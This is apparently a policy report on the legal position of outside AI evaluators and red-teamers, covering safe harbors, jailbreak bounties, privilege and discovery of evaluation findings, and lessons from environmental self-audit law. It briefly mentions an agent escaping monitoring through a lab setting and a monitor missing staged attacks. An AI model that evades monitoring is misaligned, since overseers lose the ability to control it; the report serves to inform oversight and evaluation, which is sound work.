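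SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it uses free access and computing credits from labs.

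METR has little power to make Anthropic do anything, as SE Gyges says, but he underestimates what it can achieve by publishing. In its November reports, METR told the public that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, which prompted a parliamentary committee to demand the evidence. The greater danger is that METR will contest fewer redactions than it should, which outsiders would have trouble noticing.

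### Sharing information outside agreed channels

Agreements with evaluators also determine what each employee may tell the evaluators. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. Employees can lose their jobs for helping evaluators without the company's permission, although the accusation doesn't prove that these researchers broke a rule.

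The company has a reasonable case. A lab can't protect trade secrets or security details if each employee decides what outsiders may see. If it let staff share documents informally with METR because METR has good intentions, it would struggle to discipline someone who gave the same documents to a competitor. Labs might also grant evaluators less access if they expected staff to ignore the agreed limits.

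The researchers also have a reasonable case, because a lab chooses what evaluators see, and an employee may be the only person who knows that the lab has left out something important. The investigators of the Hugging Face hack received more complete transcripts only after they noticed gaps in the first set. Someone inside the company could have spotted those gaps sooner. SB 53 protects employees who go to California's Attorney General, but it probably would not cover a disclosure to METR, which is a private nonprofit.

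Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and whether anyone had authorised them to share it. Those facts would also help to establish OpenAI's motive. If the information concerned training methods, commercial secrecy would be enough to explain the dismissals. If it concerned unreported incidents, concern about legal exposure or reputation would be a more likely motive. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar disclosures to journalists, suppliers or other companies.

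OpenAI still chose METR as one of its partners in November, so it seems to have objected to how the information reached METR rather than to METR itself. But OpenAI employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may now give shorter answers, even in approved interviews, and redaction notices would not show what they left out.

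## Do the safe harbors of security research solve the labs' problem?

A university researcher who tests a chatbot without permission risks being sued, as people who look for flaws in ordinary software long have. Those who test software have gradually won some legal protection, and extending it to AI would make testing safer for researchers. But it would do little to reduce a lab's own legal exposure, and might increase it by making damaging findings more common.

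### How security researchers won protection

Two US laws created much of the legal risk for security researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and it lets some victims sue. A researcher who shows that strangers can break into a system may do the same things a criminal would. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

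The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms of service from her own valid account could make a similar argument. But the Court left open whether a contract can limit someone's access, and a lab could still sue her for breach of contract.

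In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must aim to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, avoid harming anyone, and produce information used mainly to promote security or safety. This is only a charging policy, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies.

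Under copyright law, the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt certain activities from section 1201 every three years. Security researchers first won a broad exemption in 2015.

Companies also made their own promises to researchers. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders what they may test and how to report a flaw, and a bug bounty also pays them. Many of these policies contain a safe harbor. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. GitHub also shares the substance of a report with another affected company only if that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher.

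### What the Copyright Office decided about AI

AI researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, such as testing whether a model produces biased or sexually explicit material. The office refused in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, even though the Justice Department and some members of Congress had called for protection.

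The reasoning still helped researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 doesn't apply to three common techniques: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, said the harms researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address those harms.

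A lab can still ban a tester or sue her under other laws, and section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has nothing to do with security. The next set of copyright exemptions will not take effect until October 2027. Someone who checks whether an image generator produces racist pictures is not clearly looking for a security flaw, so the Justice Department's policy may not protect her either. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

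*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier AI, four of them already law, and found no safe harbor for researchers who use AI models to test other systems. It argues that these bills could make such work harder. A lab with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission to test the system.

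### The proposal for AI researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that labs make a legal commitment and a technical one. Under the legal commitment, a lab would not sue good-faith researchers, would treat their work as authorised under the computer-fraud law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical commitment, the lab would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers so that labs would not choose their own critics.

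Researchers would have duties in return. They would have to:

- test only the systems the lab has put in scope
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting systems or harming users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it and delete their copies

Whether someone had kept to these rules would be judged afterwards, and the lab could not be the only judge. Criminals would gain little, since they would have broken the rules.

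The evidence for a chilling effect on researchers came mainly from the experience of the proposal's 23 authors and their colleagues. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They acknowledged that their sample left out people who had avoided such research because of legal worries. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety.

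A company's promise of safe harbor can't prevent a prosecution. This matters most for tests of whether a model will produce sexual images of children, because merely possessing the results can be a crime. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that few reporting systems give researchers any guidance on such material.

*FLARE-AI* develops a related idea, coordinated flaw disclosure, which means getting a report to everyone who needs to act on it. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that labs share reports with competitors, so a researcher has to find and fill in a different form for each lab. Only three of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed accepted anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they built a form that can send one report to several labs, security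 agencies and incident databases.

### What labs have adopted

In February 2025 no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that more than a third had no public channel for reporting flaws. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But a safe harbor is of limited use if it excludes the research in question, and only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

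HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues them. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

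HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 has its own safe harbor, which applies if a researcher acted in good faith "in our sole determination". This is the kind of discretion criticized in the 2024 proposal. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic invites people to report these by email, but a researcher who does so can't be sure the safe harbor applies to her.

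OpenAI also treats jailbreaks separately. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, it accepted reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent but excluded jailbreaks. In July OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological risks an ongoing private programme that pays $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats its biosafety test. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the preceding round, the agreement covered every prompt, response, finding and communication, according to *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026). Participants have permission to test but give up the right to publish their findings.

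A lab that invites METR into its offices could hardly accuse it of hacking, so METR needs a safe harbor for security research less than an uninvited tester does. Evaluators under contract are more likely to face a claim that they revealed confidential information. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked labs to rule out retaliatory lawsuits, which suggests that evaluators did not assume they were already protected.

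### Why the lab's exposure remains

These protections all cover the tester, and none limits what a regulator or an injured person can do to the lab.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | What the tester still risks | Effect on claims against the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | State prosecution, lawsuits, account bans | None |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Anyone suing or prosecuting over a bypassed digital lock | Claims under other laws, account bans | None |
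| A lab's own safe harbor | That lab | Prosecution, claims by third parties | None, except perhaps over data breaches |
| HackerOne's AI framework | Companies that adopt it | Prosecution, claims by third parties | None, except perhaps over data breaches |

Data breaches are a narrow exception. Some privacy laws distinguish between authorised and unauthorised access, and HackerOne points out that authorising a test in advance may help a company show that the test was not a breach it had to report. This would help if a tester came across customers' conversations, but not if she discovered that a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, because the legal problem there is the model's behaviour rather than her access to it.

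A safe harbor for researchers can also leave a lab worse off, and this is more likely when findings carry high legal costs. In the earlier example with a legal cost of 80, each serious finding cost the lab 30 overall. If a safe harbor raised the chance of a serious finding from 5% to 20%, the lab's expected loss would rise from 1.5 to 6. If the legal cost were 30, each finding would be worth 20 to the lab, and the same safe harbor would raise its expected gain from 1 to 4.

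Some companies have made legal threats that suggest they feared what testing would show. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* recounts that Midjourney changed its terms to threaten account suspensions and legal action after outsiders investigated whether its image generator copied protected work. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In both cases the tests could be used as evidence against the company, so promising not to retaliate would have meant giving up a defence.

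Coordinated disclosure adds to this difficulty. When a researcher sends the same report to five labs, all five learn of the flaw on a date that outsiders can prove. This is good for safety because they can all fix it, but none of them can later tell a court that it didn't know about the flaw.

Software companies nevertheless came to accept outside testing, partly because they could not prevent it. Anyone can buy a program and take it apart, and criminals will look for flaws whether or not researchers do. The same is true of a public chatbot. If criminals are likely to find a jailbreak, the lab is usually better off hearing about it from a researcher first, and a safe harbor makes that more likely.

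This reasoning is much weaker for the access that embedded evaluators want. Outsiders cannot study a lab's unreleased models, incident records or internal monitoring unless the lab gives them access. A lab could promise never to sue any researcher and still refuse that access.

### When time to fix a flaw helps

Defenders of the security model can reply that a finding need not hurt a lab that has time to act on it. Under an agreed disclosure period, the researcher tells the lab first and publishes only after the lab has had a chance to fix the flaw. By publication, the lab has fixed the flaw the report describes, which protects users and makes the lab look responsible.

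This works well for many flaws in the software around a model. If a setting lets an agent escape monitoring, as METR found at Anthropic, engineers can change the setting and check that the fix worked. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can also protect every user at once, while traditional software companies must wait for customers to install an update. OpenAI's safety bounty reflects the difference between flaws with a clear fix and those without, since it will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they cause direct harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

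Flaws in the model itself are often harder to fix. A lab can block a particular jailbreak prompt within days, but the same trick may work again in another language or with different wording. Google says in a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug bounty, said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). After 90 days, a researcher may have to choose between publishing a method that still works and keeping quiet about a danger that the public should know about.

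A company can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A disclosure period agreed with one lab doesn't help other labs whose models share the flaw, unless someone tells them too.

A fixed disclosure deadline puts pressure on the company, because it knows the flaw will become public. In its bounty policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, and a lab with such terms could keep an unfixable flaw secret indefinitely.

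A disclosure period does not suspend the lab's legal duties. State deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident expire long before a 90-day disclosure period ends, and someone injured before the flaw is fixed could still sue.

Some of the most damaging findings are about past violations of the law, which a lab can't fix even with advance notice. For example, an evaluator may learn that a lab misled investors last year or failed to report an incident on time.

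## Can a lab keep an evaluator's findings out of court?

A lab that can't fix a damaging finding may still hope to keep it confidential. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and can subpoena outsiders such as an evaluator. A company can withhold documents and communications that are privileged, meaning it has a legal right to keep them out of court proceedings. Few reports that outside evaluators now write would qualify. A lab could improve its chances by putting lawyers in charge of the work and keeping the results from its engineers, but that would make the evaluation less useful for safety.

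### What the law protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can also cover an expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. In United States v. Kovel (1961), a federal appeals court extended it to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's tax affairs. The court added that there is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. A lab usually wants the evaluator's own advice about AI, so it would struggle to claim privilege on this basis.

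Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Courts word the test differently, but many deny protection if the company would have produced much the same document anyway. Even when a document is protected, an opponent can sometimes get it by showing that they have a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to obtain the information.

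Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The Supreme Court held in Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981) that a client can withhold what it told its lawyer about an event but must still disclose what it knows about the event. If an evaluator writes to a lab's lawyer that a monitor missed 65 of 100 staged attacks, the lab may be able to withhold the letter, but an engineer who watched the test would still have to answer questions about it under oath.

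A company can also lose, or "waive", these protections by sharing a document. Showing privileged advice to almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). An exception covers parties with a common legal interest, but an evaluator who is supposed to be independent would have trouble claiming that interest. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

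Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company usually waives it only by disclosing the document to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on. In United States v. Deloitte (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not waived protection by showing documents to its independent auditor. An evaluator bound to secrecy resembles that auditor, but a court might rule differently if the evaluator were free to publish.

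### A privilege for honest self-criticism

Labs would gain more from the self-critical analysis privilege, which would cover frank internal reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. A federal court in Washington, D.C. recognised it in Bredice v. Doctors Hospital (1970), a malpractice case in which the plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death. The court refused to order the hospital to produce them, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another's work openly if their remarks could end up in a lawsuit, and that future patients would suffer.

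The same argument applies fairly well to AI evaluations, but courts have mostly declined to accept it outside medicine. A privilege deprives a court of relevant evidence, so judges want strong proof that people would stop speaking or investigating without one. In University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for the confidential reviews that universities use to decide on tenure. It noted that Congress had not provided one and doubted that disclosure would make reviewers much less candid.

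Two later rulings matter more to labs because they apply in California. In Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the privilege does not cover routine safety reviews, because companies already have good reason to look for dangers: finding them prevents accidents and lawsuits. In terms of the earlier rule, the judges assumed that V, the value of finding and fixing a flaw, normally exceeds L, the legal cost of the finding. In Cloud v. Superior Court (1996), a California appeals court rejected the privilege because only the legislature can create privileges in that state. A lab in California would therefore need a new statute to claim the privilege, like those that many states have passed for medical peer review.

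### What decided the data-breach cases

The closest precedents are cases in which a hacked company tried to withhold a security consultant's report. Courts looked mainly at who hired the consultant, why, and who received the report.

| Company | Who hired the consultant | Purpose, as the court saw it | Who received the report | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | A separate team worked for Target's lawyers | Legal advice and defence, alongside an ordinary investigation | No sign of wide sharing outside the legal work | Yes |
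| Experian (2017) | Outside lawyers | Defending lawsuits | Outside and in-house lawyers; the incident team did not get the full report | Yes |
| Capital One (2020) | The bank and its outside lawyers, under terms the bank had already agreed | A business need to understand the breach | Lawyers, the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant | No |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside lawyers | Investigating and repairing the breach | Lawyers, some leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | No |
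| Rutter's (2021) | Outside lawyers, though the company signed the contract and paid | Finding out whether a breach had occurred | The company directly | No |

The best-known ruling is *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in June 2020. Capital One had learned in July 2019 that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million customers. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant for such emergencies. The bank's outside law firm then signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same kinds of work but report to the lawyers.

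The court accepted that Capital One expected lawsuits when Mandiant began work. But the bank could not show that Mandiant's report would have been substantially different if it had not expected lawsuits. The bank had first paid Mandiant from funds it classed as "business critical", then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal expenses.

The report's wide distribution also counted against the bank. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that the magistrate judge, who first ordered its release, treated the sharing as evidence that the bank wanted the report for business and regulatory reasons, not necessarily as a waiver. Sharing a report can therefore defeat a work-product claim even if every recipient keeps it secret.

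Clark Hill, a law firm, tried to follow Target's example after a former client sued it over a 2017 hack. The firm argued that its usual security vendor had run the ordinary investigation while another consultant, Duff & Phelps, had worked separately for its lawyers. Judge Boasberg (2021), in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, found little evidence of two investigations. The usual vendor had apparently produced no findings about the cause, and Clark Hill had said in the case that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants. The Duff & Phelps report also contained pages of advice on improving security, which suggested the firm wanted technical expertise more than legal advice.

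The reasoning in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) is more worrying for labs. Rutter's, a convenience-store chain, hired lawyers the day it received two security alerts, and the lawyers brought in the consulting company Kroll the next day. Kroll's contract described its task as finding out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania concluded that a company that didn't yet know whether it had a breach could not have been expecting a lawsuit over one. A company executive also testified that Kroll would have done the work whether or not anyone sued. Most AI evaluators are in Kroll's position, since they look for flaws that nobody has yet confirmed.

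Tests that a company commissions before any incident are even harder to protect. Schwarcz and colleagues describe how the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, which suffered a breach in 2015, tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court ordered Premera to release them because they were a normal part of running the business, even though lawyers had supervised them. The restaurant chain Arby's, however, had hired a consultant solely to help its lawyer judge whether it complied with the payment-card industry's security standard, and in 2019 the court held that their communications were privileged.

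### How fear of disclosure changed investigations

Lawyers responded to these rulings by putting less in writing. Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of his investigations produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

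Companies often went without a report when they most needed one. Several lawyers said they were least likely to request a report when a company's security was very poor or a lawsuit was likely. Some also avoided putting recommendations in writing. One feared that if a client received nine recommendations and adopted three, the victim of a later breach could use the other six against it. Many lawyers thought it was enough to give the advice orally, but investigators said that details got lost and that IT staff had more trouble getting money for repairs without a document to show their managers.

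Lawyers also restricted who could talk to the investigators, and some preferred to hire a consultant who had never worked for the client. A new consultant looked more like a legal adviser but had to learn an unfamiliar network during an emergency.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They also didn't interview companies' own general counsel, who might have described the trade-offs differently. But lawyers and investigators, whose interests differ, gave similar accounts of what had happened to written reports.

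The study found much less evidence that fear of disclosure stops companies from testing their security before an attack. Most interviewees considered this risk more theoretical than real, because the benefits of testing far outweighed the danger that someone would use the results in court. Some lawyers did soften the security assessments, and one told a security company to leave an alarming report in draft.

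This suggests that legal exposure is more likely to reduce what evaluators write down than to make labs refuse testing. But companies hire their security testers, who ordinarily don't publish their findings, so a company's lawyer can limit what they write down without cancelling the test. A lab has less control over an evaluator with editorial independence, so it might see refusing or narrowing access as safer.

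### Red teaming commissioned by a lab's lawyers

Suppose a lab's lawyers hire a red team to test a model before release. Work-product protection would probably fail, because nobody has been hurt and any lawsuit is speculative. Attorney-client privilege would also fail if the lab wanted the results mainly to improve its safeguards. Citing SB 53 wouldn't help, because a legal duty to carry out a test does not turn the results into legal advice.

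The lawyers would have a stronger privilege claim if they needed a narrow test to answer a legal question, such as whether a monitor works as the lab's published framework promises. The Arby's ruling supports this approach. California's state courts may also be more receptive than many others because they look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client. The lab would strengthen its claim by running its ordinary red teaming separately and limiting the legal report to people who need legal advice, but plaintiffs could then demand the results of the ordinary red teaming.

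A lab that already faces a lawsuit has a better chance of keeping findings out of court. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, could commission tests to prepare its defence against California over the Hugging Face hack. They would have a good chance of protecting the results from disclosure if OpenAI ran a separate investigation of the hack to guide its repairs.

Privilege also has a drawback for a lab that behaved well. In the earlier hospital example, the lab might want to show a jury that it acted quickly on an evaluator's warning. It can't normally rely on the favourable parts of a privileged report while withholding the rest, so it would have to give up the privilege to use the report in its defence.

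### A published independent evaluation

Once METR publishes an evaluation, the published text is no longer confidential. The passages a lab has redacted are not privileged, because a contractual right to remove commercial secrets from a public report does not let the lab withhold them from a court. A plaintiff can ask the lab for the unredacted version and subpoena the evaluator's notes.

The evaluator might resist part of that subpoena. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to make two business-school professors give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of Netscape, a rival software company. The court weighed the harm to research against Microsoft's need, which was weaker because Microsoft could seek much of the information from Netscape itself. An evaluator could make the same argument about interviews with a lab's engineers, but the plaintiff could still question the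 engineers directly.

To prove that the findings in even a public report are true, a plaintiff might need the evaluator to testify, because hearsay rules limit the use of out-of-court statements for that purpose. Those rules don't prevent the plaintiff from using the report to show that the lab had been warned, which may be all that a claim about the lab's knowledge requires.

### An embedded assessment with a private report

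METR and Redwood Research's full report on OpenAI's monitoring is private, but that alone does little to protect it from disclosure in court. The known facts are closer to Capital One's case than to Experian's, because technical staff received the report and could use it to improve security. OpenAI apparently did not arrange the assessment around privilege, which is modest evidence that lawyers influenced it less than they influenced many data-breach investigations.

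Charnock and colleagues raise the risk that courts will demand documents shared with evaluators. This risk is a stronger reason to withhold some documents than others. An ordinary incident report was already open to discovery in the lab's own files, so sharing it mainly gives plaintiffs a second place to look and makes them more likely to learn that it exists. But showing an evaluator board minutes that record a lawyer's advice could waive a privilege that would otherwise have held.

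A lab can reduce that risk by removing the legal advice from a document and sharing the rest. If its lawyers withhold the whole document, the evaluator loses facts that were never privileged. Evaluators could ask the lab for a list of the documents it has withheld as privileged, as parties do in lawsuits, so they can challenge claims that seem too broad.

Having the lab's lawyers hire and direct the embedded evaluator would make a privilege claim somewhat more plausible, but it would also undermine the evaluator's independence. Investigators interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues said they depended on law firms for business and were wary of suggesting work the lawyers hadn't requested. An evaluator in that position could hardly pursue unexpected findings or decide what to publish.

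### What notice and protective-order clauses can do

A notice clause in an evaluation contract would require an evaluator who receives a subpoena to tell the lab promptly, where the law allows. The lab could then ask a court to block or narrow the subpoena before the evaluator hands anything over. The contract could also bar the evaluator from disclosing more than the law requires. It could set out who pays the evaluator's legal fees, which matters to a small nonprofit facing a large document request.

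Such a clause gives the lab time to object, but no grounds for the objection. A promise of confidentiality doesn't bind an injured person, and labeling an evaluator's report privileged in the contract doesn't make it privileged.

A protective order can limit who sees a document and how they may use it. The contract can require the evaluator to support the lab's request for one, but only a court can grant it. When Capital One had to give the plaintiffs Mandiant's report, such an order covered it. For a lab, an order could keep training methods from competitors and details of an unfixed flaw from attackers. It would do much less to protect the lab from liability, because the plaintiffs' lawyers could still read the report and use it to prove what the lab knew. The court might also make parts of the report public at trial.

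Contracts can also require evaluators to delete their notes after a set period, which leaves less for anyone to subpoena. But a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so a lab could not safely enforce a deletion clause after a serious incident. Routine deletion would also remove the records evaluators need in order to check, months later, whether the lab fixed the problems they found.

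## What happened when other industries shielded self-audits?

Courts seldom protect a company's routine safety reviews, so companies in several industries have asked legislators and regulators for protection. Environmental auditing offers the most evidence about what such protection achieves. More than half of US states passed laws that kept companies' pollution audits secret or spared the companies fines, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced penalties for companies that reported and fixed the violations they found. The state laws don't appear to have increased auditing. EPA's offer attracted thousands of disclosures, but mainly of minor violations.

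### Secrecy, immunity or a lower fine

In an environmental audit, a company checks whether its plants obey pollution law. By the 1980s the law had become so complex that an audit was likely to find a violation, and the report could then help prove that the company had known about it. State legislators offered two kinds of protection. An audit privilege keeps the report out of legal proceedings and often away from regulators. An immunity law spares a company penalties for violations that it finds in an audit and reports. In *Privilege by Design*, Hester (2022) counts 27 states that have passed one or both since 1993. Idaho, Illinois, Montana and New Hampshire later repealed theirs or let them expire.

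These laws usually have exceptions. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill from a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, denies the privilege to companies that wilfully disregard environmental law or keep violating it. If the state wants an audit report, a judge can review it privately and decide whether to release it.

EPA opposed both kinds of law and offered lower fines instead. Its fines normally have one part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule and another that punishes it according to how serious the violation was. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which revised a policy from 1995, the agency waives the punitive part if the company meets nine conditions. The company must:

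- find the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance
- find it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement already requires
- tell EPA in writing within 21 days of having good reason to suspect it
- find and report it before a regulator, whistleblower or outside complaint would have exposed it
- correct it, normally within 60 days, and repair any harm
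- take steps to stop it from happening again
- have no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five
- have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broken no specific order or settlement
- cooperate with EPA

A company that meets every condition except the one about audits and compliance systems gets 75% off the punitive part. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing required equipment and the punitive part would be $800,000. The factory would pay $1 million if an inspector found the violation, $400,000 if the factory reported it after finding it by chance, and $200,000 if the factory reported it after an audit. EPA generally doesn't recommend prosecuting companies that meet the conditions, although it may recommend charges against individual managers. It also promises not to routinely request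 audit reports.

Both sides accepted that fear of penalties could discourage audits, but they disagreed about whether companies needed secrecy. EPA argued that privilege could keep injured people, as well as prosecutors, from learning what caused a violation and what harm it did. It also argued that a company should not keep the money it saved by breaking the law, because the savings could let it undercut competitors that had paid to comply. EPA threatened to withhold some states' authority to run federal programmes if they kept broad shields, and Texas and Michigan amended their laws in 1997 to meet federal requirements.

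Supporters of privilege replied that companies couldn't rely on EPA's promise. The policy is only guidance, and a state agency or a citizens' group can still sue over a violation a company has disclosed to EPA. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, 12% of firms said regulators had used voluntarily provided audit results against them. Hester adds that the exclusion for serious harm discourages the companies with the most reason to audit. But EPA invoked the exclusion fewer than a dozen times among the nearly 28,000 facilities that disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020.

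Hester, who has worked on privilege disputes, argues that two decades of state privilege laws did not weaken enforcement. He concedes that the same evidence can support EPA's position, because companies also audited widely under a federal policy that offered them no privilege.

### Did the state laws lead to more audits?

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants in more than 30 states. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports the results for states with a privilege or immunity law, states with only an audit policy, and states with neither.

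| | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Plants that audited when surveyed | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing rates did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. If the groups were of similar size, the survey could have missed an effect of a few percentage points but probably not a large one. Among managers who knew that their state had an audit law, 62% said the law had made no difference to their company's programme.

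Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which had paid for the survey and opposed these laws. But EPA did not write the questions or the survey report, and later researchers reached a similar conclusion with other data. In *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, Khanna and Diah (2011) studied facilities owned by S&P 500 companies and found no significant effect of privilege or immunity laws on auditing. They modeled auditing and compliance as linked decisions, since companies that choose to audit may differ from those that don't.

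One reason for the lack of effect may be that the state shields were weak. A state law does not bind EPA when it enforces federal law, and federal courts had refused to recognise an audit privilege in government investigations. Even in states with audit laws, 47% of the plants that did not audit said a very important reason was that regulators might obtain a report and use it against them. The national survey therefore provides little evidence about what a shield that covered every regulator and court would achieve.

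Companies also had other reasons to audit. In the 1998 survey, 90% of plants said a very important reason was to find and correct violations before inspectors found them. Khanna and Diah found that facilities were more likely to audit if their parent company had faced past inspections or greater liability for cleaning up toxic sites.

In 1996, EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would begin the following year. Twelve disclosed violations. In Missouri, 45 rock-crushing companies accepted a similar three-month offer and paid an average of about $20,000 each. EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward, and settled the last of those cases for about $400,000. These campaigns had no comparison group, so they don't show how many companies would have come forward for the reduced penalties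 alone.

The survey's main limitation for AI is that it counted audits without measuring how thorough they were, so it would have missed companies that audited less deeply.

### What companies chose to report

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used EPA's policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In EPA's own survey of users, 88% said they would use the policy again, but the survey left out companies that had considered the policy but decided not to use it.

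Most of the violations that companies disclosed to EPA were not very serious. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared disclosed violations with others in EPA's records from 1994 to 1999, looking at the laws broken, the types of violation and the average fines. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, summarises their main finding as being that a typical disclosure concerned something like a failure to file a required report. Disclosed violations were also less severe than those EPA discovered, judging by the fine before any discount.

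A fine is an imperfect measure of severity, since failing to report a large store of toxic chemicals could endanger firefighters. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found the same pattern when it compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 violators that did not. Companies tended to use the policy more for violations of reporting requirements than for emissions or permit violations, and large companies used it more than small ones.

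The same study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. This seems to contradict EPA's experience with the steel mills, but the two may be compatible. A company that fears inspectors has a reason to find violations and fix them without reporting them, and will report them only if it expects someone to discover them anyway. EPA told the mills when inspectors would come, so they had a stronger reason to report than a company facing an ordinary risk of inspection.

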